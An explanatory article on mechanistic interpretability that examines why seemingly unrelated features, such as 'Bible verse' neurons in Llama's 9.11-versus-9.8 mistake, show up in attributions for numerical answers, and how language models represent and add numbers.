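# Why unrelated features appear to influence numbers and counts in language models

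## What does it mean for a feature to influence a number?

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or digits. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs again, so it produces the answer to a sum in the same way as the next word of a sentence. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which parts of a model's internal activity produced a given token. They divide that activity into features, units that they treat as standing for one thing each, such as the French language or a number ending in 5. When the token is a number, the features they identify as influential sometimes include one for an unrelated subject, such as Bible verses when the model is comparing two decimals.

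A researcher studying a model that completes "36+59=" with "95" might rank the features by how much each contributed to that answer and find one labeled "religious texts" near the top. This example is invented, but *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) followed the same sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024, and found mostly relevant features, for the last digits and for the rough size of the total. Nobody seems to have measured how often unrelated features rank high on number tokens. The evidence consists of case studies and work on each mechanism that could cause this, and most of it comes from small or old models.

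### From text to a number

What counts as "the answer" depends on how a model splits numbers into tokens. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, list PaLM, the early Llama models and the Qwen models among those that give each digit its own token. Newer Llama models and the latest open GPT models have a token for every number of up to three digits. According to *IGC* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B splits longer numbers from the left into groups of three digits, so 12345 becomes "123" and "45".

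Llama 3.1 treats "95" as one token, but Gemma 2 splits it into two single-digit tokens. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) points out that this gives the models different tasks. A model with multi-digit tokens must solve the whole sum in one pass, while Gemma 2 9B needs only the next digit and can leave the rest for later passes. In Gemma, a feature that influences the answer therefore influences the "9" or the "5", and the features that influence one digit may be quite different from those that influence the other.

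The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), which passes through a stack of layers. In the standard design, which *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) summarises, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works at one position at a time and consists of neurons, simple units that each respond to some pattern in the vector. Both parts read from the residual stream, the vector at each position that all the layers share, and add their output to it. Everything the model has computed at the "=" sign, whether about scripture, arithmetic or punctuation, is in that one vector, so a feature for any subject could affect the number the model outputs.

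At the end, the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. The result is a raw score per token, the logit. Logits become probabilities through the softmax formula:

p(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

The relative probability of two tokens depends only on the difference between their logits. If "95" has a logit of 12 and "96" has 10, then "95" is e², or about 7.4, times as likely. A feature that adds 1 to the logit of every number doesn't change that ratio. It makes the model more likely to produce a number instead of a word, but doesn't favour "95" over other numbers. Raising the probability of all numbers and favouring a particular one can both be described as "influence on the answer", so they are easy to confuse.

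### Neurons, dictionaries and labels

Neurons are the obvious candidates for features. Some respond to one clear thing, but many respond to several unrelated subjects. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced superposition in tiny networks on synthetic data and found that it helps when each feature is rarely active, since rare features seldom interfere with each other. However, a neuron that responds to several subjects does not prove superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which two features have directions that do not overlap but lie at an angle to the neurons, so every neuron responds to both.

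Because neurons respond to a mix of things, researchers train a dictionary, which is a set of features that can approximate the model's activity using only a few at a time. A sparse autoencoder does this for the activity at one point in the model. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can stand in for that step of the computation. The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, so the features miss a fair amount of the activity.

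Features don come with names, so someone looks at the passages on which a feature is most active, and perhaps at the tokens it promotes directly, and writes a short description, or a language model drafts one. These descriptions can be wrong even in easy cases. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found many mistakes in the labels they had written from text examples alone. For instance, they had labelled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it was actually for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Other features clearly respond to more than one thing. One that they grouped under Michael Jordan was more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan.

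The label "religious texts" means that the passages that activated the feature most strongly looked religious to the person or model that wrote the label. The feature may be only weakly active on the "=" sign of a sum, and Ameisen and colleagues note that weak activations often occur in a mix of unrelated contexts.

### Activation, attribution and intervention

Three different measurements can all lead someone to say that a feature "mattered".

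A feature's activation is how strongly it is active on a given token. A single run of the model is enough to measure it. If a "religious texts" feature is active on the "=" sign, the feature was present there, but later layers may or may not have used it.

Attribution estimates how much the feature contributed to a chosen output, here the logit of "95". A common version, gradient times activation, multiplies the feature's activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. This accounts for downstream effects but doesn't involve changing the model. For that reason, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) calls its own attribution scores correlational and tests them separately.

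To intervene on a feature, researchers change its activation and rerun the model. Ablation sets the activation to zero, or to another fixed value such as its average. Activation patching replaces it with the feature's value from another prompt. The two methods can give different results. Suppose "religious texts" is equally active on "36+59=" and "36+51=". Patching its value from one prompt into the other changes nothing, because the value is the same in both. Ablation might still disrupt the answer, because the feature could be helping the model to produce a number at all. Ameisen and colleagues mention "this is a math problem" features of roughly this sort, which they regard as necessary but boring.

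A dictionary reconstructs the model's activity imperfectly, so putting the reconstruction back into the model changes the output even before any feature is edited. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP* therefore compares each ablation with a run that uses the unedited reconstruction. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, add the reconstruction error back instead.

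Guo and colleagues also give an example in which a feature's statistical rank doesn't match its effect when ablated. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. They ranked features using only how activations vary with the output across prompts. Ablating the top feature barely changed the probability, but ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been making "Turkish" less likely. They chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common such mismatches are.

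The gradient estimate predicted both of those results well. Across GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks that included addition and two-digit subtraction, it got the direction of the effect right in 91 to 97% of the ablations that had any effect. Predictions from activations alone were right in 17 to 35%. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) supports this with a smaller test of 303 ablations in Pythia-410M. The size of the attribution score had a correlation of 0.987 with the size of the effect on the chosen output, while activation alone had a correlation of 0.896 with the change in the model's predictions over its whole vocabulary. Removing a strongly active feature tends to change some of the model's predictions whatever the feature stands for, so a change across the vocabulary is poor evidence that the feature had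 to do with 95.

The attribution list seems trustworthy on average. But a researcher who is puzzled by "religious texts" picked that feature because it looked wrong. Scoring mistakes that are rare among all features could be quite common among the ones that look wrong, and we can't tell from these averages whether they are.

An attribution graph extends the score from single features to chains of them. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's MLPs with transcoder features, freeze the attention patterns at their values on a given prompt, and add error terms so that the outputs match the original exactly. The nodes of the graph are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. The weight of an edge from a feature is the feature's activation times the strength of its direct connection to the target. A feature's influence is the sum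 over all paths from it to the output, calculated with the absolute values of the edges, so a feature can rank high in the graph for "95" even if it lowers the logit of 95. A pruning step then removes about nine in ten nodes. Because the graph describes a substitute for the model, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, treat it as a source of hypotheses to test by intervening on the original. They found it gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

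### Five explanations for the same list

Suppose the researcher now ablates "religious texts" and reruns the sum. What should happen depends on why the feature was on the list.

A feature may appear to influence a number because of a scoring error, meaning that it has a high attribution but removing it hardly changes the output. The logits for "95" and competing answers then stay roughly the same. A null result needs careful interpretation, though, because removing one of several features with similar roles may change very little. Ameisen and colleagues often found many such features in one graph, and they often had to push features to a negative multiple of their original value before the predictions of Haiku or their research model changed meaningfully.

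With interference, the feature has a real effect on the output, but the effect isn't useful. The direction that the scripture feature adds happens to overlap with the direction for "95", so removing the feature lowers the logit of "95" somewhat. On other sums, the same feature would shift the logits of other numbers, whether or not they were correct. Over many sums, ablating it should leave accuracy about the same or improve it slightly.

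A dictionary artefact is a feature or connection that comes from how the dictionary was trained rather than from the model. Numbers may be especially prone to this. A joint review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others from five organisations reports that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Other work finds that models represent numbers along a helix, but attribution graphs show separate features for particular combinations of inputs. Ablation is an awkward test for artefacts. If the artefact is a connection that exists only in the substitute model, removing the feature from the original model does nothing, and the result looks like a scoring error. If the artefact is the feature itself, removing it still subtracts a real vector from the residual stream, so the output may well change. A second dictionary, trained on the same model with different settings, would be more informative,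 since the feature might not appear in it.

The feature may also do arithmetic that its label missed. If so, removing it should damage the sum in an orderly way, for example by leaving the size of the answer about right but making the last digit wrong. The Haiku feature for "ending in 6 plus ending in 9" shows how a label could miss arithmetic. It is also active on academic citations, including one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding the volume number to 1959 gives the publication year, 1995. Anyone who had seen only those passages would have called it a citation feature. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

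Finally, the label may be accurate, and the model may have learned a link to numbers from its training text that it uses. Religious writing is full of chapter and verse numbers, which follow their own patterns. If the model learned such an association, removing the feature would shift its predictions away from those patterns. That could help or hurt on "36+59=", depending on whether the patterns favour 95. It should make predictions worse on actual scripture references, where the association is useful. Interference isn't useful on any body of text, which is the main difference between the two.

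People call all five cases "spurious", although in the last two the feature is useful on at least some text. Several of the explanations can also be true at once. A dictionary might merge a direction for verse numbers with one for pairs of two-digit numbers, the merged feature's label might describe only the verse numbers, and the attribution score might overstate the feature's total effect. Ablating the feature would then have a modest effect on "95", only partly due to arithmetic, and a single run on one sum could not separate the arithmetic part from the rest.

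## Which unrelated features have been found behind numerical mistakes?

The case of Bible verses in a decimal comparison comes from Transluce, a non-profit research lab. In October 2024 the lab released Monitor, an interface that shows which neurons are active in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and lets users suppress or strengthen them. In *Monitor*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2024) used the interface to investigate a well-known mistake. When they asked the model whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, it chose 9.11.

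The labels in Monitor come from separate work at the same lab. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to describe neurons and released a description of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On automated metrics, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. Monitor ranks neurons by their attribution to a chosen token, and an automatic check called the AI linter picks out clusters that look spurious. For 9.8 and 9.11, Monitor surfaced neurons labelled September 11, gravity and Bible verses, probably because 9.11 looks like a date, gravitational acceleration is 9.8 metres per second squared, and either number could be a chapter and verse.

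The chosen token was the word "larger" in the model's answer, so the neurons contributed to a judgment about two numbers that were already in the prompt. This doesn't show that Bible neurons make a model more likely to produce particular digits when it writes out a sum.

### A test on 1,280 comparisons

One wrong answer could be a fluke, so Meng and colleagues tested the model on 1,280 comparisons of the same kind, X.Y against X.Z, with X from 1 to 20, Y from 6 to 9 and Z from 10 to 13. They used two question templates and put the numbers in both orders. The model got 55% right. It got between 54% and 57% after they zeroed 500 neurons chosen at random, and 76% after they zeroed 500 "Bible verse" neurons. They also tried a combined set, which scored 79% according to a table in their write-up and 77% according to the text.

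A rise from 55% to 76% means roughly 270 more correct answers, with nearly half of the errors gone. Removing the neurons changed the answers, so scoring error can't explain the rise, at least for the group as a whole. A dictionary artefact can't explain it either, because neurons are parts of the model itself. But Meng and colleagues removed all 500 neurons together, so many of the individual neurons may have had no effect.

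In all 1,280 questions, Y is a single digit of 6 or more and Z starts with a 1, so X.Y is always the larger number. A model that always picked the number with fewer digits would score 100% without comparing the values. Zeroing the Bible neurons may have improved the model's comparisons, or it may have made the model more likely to choose the shorter number. Either change would raise the score.

The baseline is also close to the 50% a model would get by ignoring the numbers' values and always choosing the first number (or always the second), since each pair appears in both orders. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) asked nine models to compare pairs such as 5.7 × 10² and 580, and Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always answered with the second number.

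The 76% result is evidence about the Bible neurons only. Just 28 of the 1,280 questions contain 9.8 or 9.11, so the test is nearly useless for judging the September 11 and gravity neurons. It does suggest that the Bible neurons' effect isn't specific to 9.8 and 9.11, because 28 questions couldn't account for 270 extra correct answers.

The random neurons are a useful but fairly weak control. Most of them are probably barely active on a short question about decimals, whereas neurons for verse references may well be active on any number with a separator, so zeroing the verse neurons should disturb the model more. Zeroing can also give neurons values they rarely take in normal operation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) mention this risk in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a later study from the same lab. In their main experiments, they set neurons to their average activation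 instead. They also switched to a different attribution method.

Suppression didn't work for neurons about climbing. This is slightly surprising if the order of verses is the problem, because American climbing grades follow the same order (5.11 is harder than 5.9). Meng and colleagues also warn about overfitting. If researchers try several subjects and keep the ones that raise the score, part of the gain may be luck with that set of questions.

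### What the Bible neurons might be doing

Meng and colleagues suggest that the Bible neurons may lead the model to treat the numbers as chapter and verse. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, so a model that applies this order to decimals will choose 9.11 as the larger number. This learned association would be useful for reading scripture but cause errors here. The explanation fits the result quite well, since verse order gives the wrong answer to all 1,280 questions.

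They also consider distraction, in which too many concepts are active at once and the irrelevant ones get in the way of those the model needs for the comparison. This is close to interference. If so, the subject of the irrelevant concepts wouldn't matter, and zeroing any large set of active but irrelevant neurons should help. It would be worth testing this with neurons for subjects that have nothing to do with ordered numbers.

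Alternatively, the neurons may have several roles, with a label that names only one. There is good evidence that this happens in Llama. *A Geometric Calculator*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that take part in arithmetic on plain numbers as well as on days and months. However, if the Bible neurons helped the model compare decimals, removing them should have made it worse. Their other roles would have to hurt the model's performance on these questions.

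Even "Bible verses" could refer to a religion or to a way of writing numbers. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features, has a dictionary feature from the same model. One language model labelled it "religious texts", and another described it as active on verse references and markers such as "1:16". This feature is not one of the neurons in Monitor, but if it turned up in a decimal comparison, it would look absurd under the first label, while the second would suggest a feature for two numbers joined by punctuation, as in 9.11.

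That makes it hard to separate the verse theory from the simpler possibility that the model reads the digits after the point as a whole number, in which case 11 is more than 8. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, attributes this to the tokenizer, which often splits 9.11 into the tokens "9", "." and "11", while 9.9 ends in the token "9". On Ni's account, the model compares the last tokens. Ni doesn't test this explanation on that pair, but reading the digits as a whole number predicts the same wrong answers as verse order on all 1,280 questions.

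The two theories may both be true. Some neurons could have learned from many kinds of text, including Bible verses, to treat the digits after a separator as a whole number. If they were most active on scripture, they would be labeled as Bible-related, but they might still contribute to the mistake on decimals for reasons that have little to do with scripture.

### Rupees and the letter r

A user commenting on Transluce's launch letter described asking Llama how many r's are in "berry". The model answered zero, and Monitor showed clusters of neurons about currency and Indian cities. The user took these to be reactions to "Rs", the abbreviation for rupees. After the user suppressed them, the model correctly answered two.

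This is one uncontrolled example. The comment doesn't mention a comparison with random neurons or a test on other words, and two is a likely answer once something changes the model's answer from zero. The user had also been trying for a while to fix letter-counting errors with sparse autoencoders before "finally" succeeding in Monitor. The rupee explanation is appealing because the question contained "rs", which is ambiguous. If it is right, the neurons were related to the prompt, because they responded to a plausible reading of it.

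### Prompt format and even-numbered heads

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) traced the 9.11 mistake in the same model to the format of the prompt. The model answered correctly when "Answer:" followed the question, but it chose 9.11 when the same question appeared between "Q:" and "A:" or in the model's usual chat format. According to Sandoval, the online version of Monitor supports only the "Q:" and "A:" format. If so, slightly different wording might have prevented the mistake that Meng and colleagues investigated.

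Sandoval looked for where the formats diverge by using activation patching, which here meant copying activations from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one. Copying whole layers produced gibberish. Copying only the attention part at layer 10 made the model switch to the right answer, 9.8, but doing the same at layer 9 or 11 did not. Copying in the other direction made the prompt that had worked fail.

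Layer 10 has 32 attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own pattern. Sandoval reports that any eight of the sixteen even-numbered heads are enough to repair the answer, that seven are never enough, and that the odd-numbered heads don't help.

The effect of the format is believable, and anyone with the model can check it. The rest is much less certain. The paper reports 1,000 successful repairs in 1,000 trials, with a 95% confidence interval from 99.7% to 100%. But every trial used the same prompt at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. Apart from tiny numerical differences, every run should produce the same text, so the result is closer to one observation than to 1,000. The interval can't be used to predict what would happen with other numbers.

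Sandoval gives the error rate for the chat format as 95% in one place and 100% in another. For other models, Sandoval reports rates such as 85% and 95% from ten runs each, although ten runs can only give multiples of 10%.

Sandoval tried five pairs of decimals. The model made the mistake on two of them, 9.8 against 9.11 and 10.9 against 10.11, and the repair worked only on 9.8 against 9.11. Sandoval nevertheless describes the repair as working on 80% of the pairs. The model got 8.7 against 8.12 right in both formats, so 9.8 and 9.11 may be an unusually bad pair. That result also fits the 55% in the larger test, where the model was right about as often as it was wrong.

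The claim about even-numbered heads would be remarkable if true, because the numbering is arbitrary and training has no obvious reason to treat even-numbered and odd-numbered heads differently. *LEMON* (2026) gives an example of how little a head's number means. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers of 32 heads, and some heads in each show a signal associated with made-up answers. At layer 30, head 13, the signal is near its maximum in Llama and absent in Mistral.

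The paper also contradicts itself about the heads, and no replication seems to have appeared, so the head result deserves little weight for now. The introduction says that the repair needs all 32 heads and that no smaller set achieves even partial success. One figure's caption describes each even-numbered head as succeeding on its own, while a table lists a success rate of zero for a single head. Sandoval describes testing every combination of heads within the even and odd groups, 50 times each. That would take more than six million runs, which is hard to reconcile with the stated computing time of four to five hours. An appendix lists the failing "Q:" and "A:" prompt as the one that works. The paper's link to its saved activations still has a placeholder where the account name should be.

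Sandoval found some features that might count as unrelated to numbers. Two features in a dictionary for layer 10, one described as detecting the "Q:" and "A:" format and the other as detecting question prefixes, were about 1.5 and 1.6 times as active when the model failed. But these descriptions are based on activation patterns, and Sandoval leaves ablating individual features to future work. An appendix also lists the same feature indices and ratios for layer 13, even though that layer would have its own dictionary.

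The paper includes a more direct check on Monitor. Sandoval ran the tool's code locally and tried to correct the mistake by steering eight neurons that were more active in the chat format, but this failed. The failure is weak evidence against Meng and colleagues' result, because they had zeroed 500 neurons and chosen them by subject rather than by format.

Both accounts could be partly right. The format might change what information reaches the later layers, and the Bible neurons might then affect how the model uses it. Rerunning the 1,280 comparisons with "Answer:" at the end could test this. If the model already gets most of them right, the Bible neurons matter only in formats that cause the mistake.

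### Other comparison errors and newer models

*Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs* reports the closest thing to a replication of the neuron result, on a different model, Google's small Gemma-2-2B-IT. The experiment used yes-or-no questions and gradients to rank neurons in the last layer by how much they contributed to the gap between "Yes" and "No". Ablating the 50 most harmful neurons raised accuracy a lot for integers of equal length and for decimals of different lengths.

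No subject labels were involved, so an improvement after ablation can be explained without reference to scripture or terrorism. The post attributes the errors to a bias towards "Yes" that the last layer adds to an otherwise correct comparison. A similar concern applies to the 1,280 decimals, where a change in the model's bias towards one type of answer could look like better arithmetic.

Yuchi and colleagues also found that models can encode which of two numbers is larger and still give the wrong answer. On pairs that mixed ordinary and scientific notation, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 55% of the time, but a simple classifier trained on its internal activity could identify the larger number 95% of the time. As they point out, this doesn't show that the model uses that information. But the error could still arise between the comparison and the answer, as the distraction theory requires.

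According to a footnote in the same paper, the models compared numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy, whereas Meng and colleagues got 55% from Llama on ordinary decimals. The match between the two 55% figures is probably a coincidence, since the tasks differ. The conflict between the 100% and 55% results most likely comes from the choice of numbers, as the test behind the footnote may have included few or no pairs in which the longer decimal is the smaller one. Differences in the prompts could matter too.

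Models may make some mistakes on close numbers simply because close numbers are harder to compare. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tested seven Qwen3 and Olmo-3 models on comparing quantities with units, and all of them became less accurate as the quantities got closer. In the decimal test, the two numbers always differ by between 0.47 and 0.80, so this difficulty could account for part of the 45% error rate.

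Attention looks less promising as a general place to repair numerical mistakes. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examined sign errors in larger Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and found no single attention head that carried the wrong sign. In Qwen, zeroing all the attention in one late layer corrected none of 191 errors. Sign errors differ from wrong comparisons, so this doesn't refute the layer-10 result, but it gives no reason to expect that result to generalise.

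Frontier models probably no longer make the original mistake. In an undated poll, Opper's *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3 and Claude Fable 5 all answered correctly. Each model answered only once, and the puzzle is now so well known that familiarity may partly explain the correct answers. Claude Fable 5 even described the common mistake of reading the numbers as software versions.

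Ni writes that the error persists in state-of-the-art models, but the survey's own experiments use broader sets of number tasks and don't single out this pair. They do show that early 2026 models still made basic numerical mistakes. On one benchmark, GPT-5.4 got 77% right with numbers of ordinary length and 40% with longer ones. Claude Opus 4.6 got 82% and 50%. Gemini 3 reached 85% on the longer numbers with extended reasoning.

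Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat version numbers as decimals. 16x Eval, a company that tests models, asked which version is bigger, 9.9 or 9.11. For software the answer is 9.11, but Gemini 2.5 Pro chose 9.9 and explained it with decimal arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 9.11, although its explanation also confused versions with decimals. A model has to distinguish between kinds of numbers, and features for dates, verses or versions could help it do so.

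## How do language models represent numbers and add them?

In the models whose internals researchers have examined, many features each supply part of the answer to an addition problem, such as its last digit or its rough size. This differs from the method children learn at school, which adds digits column by column and carries the one. A Bible feature would be out of place in column addition, and quite a few of the features these models use to add would also look odd to anyone expecting that method.

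### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers each and found that most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If a model stored a number as one quantity, like a position on a ruler, noise would instead cause near misses, so a model adding up to 833 might answer 831 or 834. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected a single digit, as in 823 instead of 833.

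The model also compared pairs of whole numbers below 1,000 that differed in only one digit. It was right 94% of the time when the ones digit differed, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. So it did about as well on pairs like 121 and 122 as on pairs like 121 and 221. This is hard to explain if the model represents numbers as positions on a line. By contrast, the Qwen3 and Olmo-3 models got worse at comparing quantities with units as the quantities got closer.

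Levy and Geva studied how language models store digits by training probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a value from a model's internal activity. Their probes place each digit on a circle, 36 degrees per step, so that 9 is next to 0. For 375, the hundreds digit should be at 108 degrees, the tens digit at 252 and the units digit at 180. The probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Mistral, unlike Llama, has one token per digit, so the result doesn't seem to depend on how the tokenizer splits numbers. Accuracy was below 20% in most other bases. Probes that used one circle for the whole number were right less than 1% of the time.

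To test whether the model uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave Llama prompts such as "375+0=" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change 375 to 325. The output matched the prediction exactly in 10 to 15% of cases, compared with 0.1% expected by chance, and was close in about half. So the circles do affect the answer, but the model may also store the number in another form, or may have passed on some of the information before the layer where they intervened.

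### Waves and the helix

Other researchers describe the same kind of structure as waves. A wave with a period of 2 repeats every two numbers, which separates odd from even. A wave with a period of 10 tracks the last digit, and a wave with a very long period roughly indicates the number's size. Fourier analysis is the standard way to split a pattern into waves like these.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, looked for such waves in GPT-2-XL, an old model with about 1.5 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned to add numbers up to 260. It got 99.7% of new sums right. They found strong waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, along with long ones, and then filtered some of them out:

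- Without the long waves in the MLPs, accuracy fell to 36%. The model usually kept the right last digit but missed by 10, 50 or 100.
- Without the short waves in attention, accuracy fell to 78%, and the errors were smaller than 6.

The rough size and the last digit are therefore at least partly separate in this model, and it can lose one while keeping the other.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the waves into one formula. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and modelled the activity for a number *a* as

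helix(a) = C × B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

B(a) lists nine values. The first is the number itself, and the other eight give its position on four circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C, fitted to the model's activity, converts these values into a vector in the residual stream. A point that goes round a circle while moving steadily along a line traces a helix, hence the name.

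For 36, the list is

B(36) = [36, 1, 0, 0.31, 0.95, −0.81, −0.59, −0.64, 0.77]

On the circle with a period of 10, for example, 36 is six tenths of the way round, at 216 degrees. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, same as 0° | multiple of 5 |
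| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, same as 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | last two digits are 95 |

The last row probably isn't enough on its own, because neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the largest circle and a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle with a period of 10, they are 36 degrees apart. The straight-line part of the representation isn't precise enough either. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line that matched GPT-J's number representations almost perfectly (an R² of 0.997), but adding along this line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

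The best evidence that GPT-J uses the helix comes from activation patching. Researchers replaced the model's activity for the first number in an addition problem with its activity for a different number, then measured how much the logit of the new correct sum rose. It rose by up to 8.3 with the model's real activity, 7.2 with activity calculated from the helix formula and 3.1 with activity calculated from a polynomial. On some other tasks, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than a generic summary of the activity with the same number of dimensions, so it doesn't fully explain how the model represents numbers.

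In GPT-J, attention heads in layers 9 to 14 mostly carry the helices for the two numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into logits. It isn't clear how the MLPs combine the two helices. They could use the formula cos(x+y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate that step in the model. The helix for the sum fits Llama 3.1 8B less well than the other two models, and the researchers think Llama likely uses a modified method.

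The circles help explain GPT-J's mistakes. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low 46% of the time and 10 too high 28% of the time. The numbers 85, 95 and 105 are at the same positions on the three smaller circles, so only the largest circle and the line distinguish them. The sums with these errors were no more likely to involve carrying, which suggests that failure to carry was not the cause. The model gives somewhat higher logits to smaller numbers whatever the sum, which may be why it is more often 10 too low than 10 too high.

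### Similar waves in different models

Representations like these seem to be common. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared eight open models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The vectors for number tokens had the same 63 strongest frequencies in every model, while the vectors for random tokens did not. Probes based on waves could also read numbers from ordinary sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking, usually with over 90% accuracy.

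The probes did worst in the first and last layers. According to Štefánik and colleagues, the models spread information about a number over most of the available dimensions in those layers, and these dimensions also carry information about language. In the middle layers, the models keep all the information about a number in a small set of dimensions. If that's right, numbers share more dimensions with other subjects near the output than in the middle of the model.

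Finding waves in a model doesn't prove that it can calculate with them. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports similar waves in classical word embeddings, an older kind of word vector not designed for arithmetic. Only some of the systems it examined cleanly encode remainders, such as what is left after dividing by 10. When the researchers changed the training data so that numbers no longer appeared alongside their usual text, the waves remained but remainders became harder to read with probes.

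Ordinary text can teach a model something useful about numbers. Zhou and colleagues trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch to add, and it reached only 54% accuracy. When they gave it number vectors copied from a model already trained on text, it reached 100%. It is therefore plausible that a model's knowledge of numbers is partly tied to the words around them, although neither result shows that a particular subject, such as scripture, affects a particular sum.

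### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graph for "36+59=" shows a similar division of labour, this time between dictionary features.

The first path works out the rough size of the answer. Features for the approximate size of each number feed into a feature for adding something near 57. That feature feeds into another for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which promotes a feature for a sum near 92. The numbers in these labels are the middles of fuzzy ranges, so they don't add up exactly.

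The second path finds the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 feeds into a feature for adding such a number. That feature, combined with the information that the other number ends in 6, activates a lookup feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which promotes a feature for sums ending in 5. The lookup feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and Haiku also uses it outside plain sums, as in the journal citations.

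The model then combines the two results. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, which is 3 away, while 85 is 7 away. So 95 gets the most support from the two paths together, and late features for "the sum ends in 95" and for the token itself complete the answer. The full graph also has a path of medium precision, which helps narrow down the size. None of the features in this account carries a one. The carry appears only indirectly, because the rough size is in the nineties rather than the eighties.

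When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But when they traced how it had produced 95 in that conversation, they found the same kinds of features and the same rough-size and last-digit paths as before.

### Why the model needs lookup features

Ameisen and colleagues explain why a single feature can't detect every sum that ends in 5 by reading the two numbers directly, without the lookup step. Such a feature adds a signal from the first number to a signal from the second and becomes active if the total is high enough.

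Take a feature that is meant to detect sums equal to 5. It has to be active on 1+4 and on 2+3. If u is the signal from the first number, v is the signal from the second, and the feature is active when the total is above zero, then

u(1) + v(4) > 0 and u(2) + v(3) > 0

Adding the two totals and regrouping them gives

[u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)] > 0

Whatever the signals are, at least one of the brackets must be positive, so the feature is also active on 1+3 or 2+4, even though these sum to 4 and 6.

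A lookup feature's task is simpler because it only needs to recognise one combination. It could receive a signal of 1 if the first number ends in 6 and another signal of 1 if the second ends in 9. With a threshold of 1.5, it would activate only when it received both. A later feature can then respond to any of the ten combinations of last digits whose sum ends in 5, from 0+5 to 9+6.

The argument applies to ordinary neurons and to the features in Haiku's dictionary. Llama's gated neurons can avoid this limit because they multiply two totals together. For example, when the sum is a whole number, (sum − 4.5) × (5.5 − sum) is positive only if the sum is 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that gating is why their helix fits Llama less well. The natural building blocks for addition may therefore differ between models, and some models may not have Haiku's lookup features.

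### What happens when researchers interfere with the sum

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features in Haiku to the negative of their normal values.

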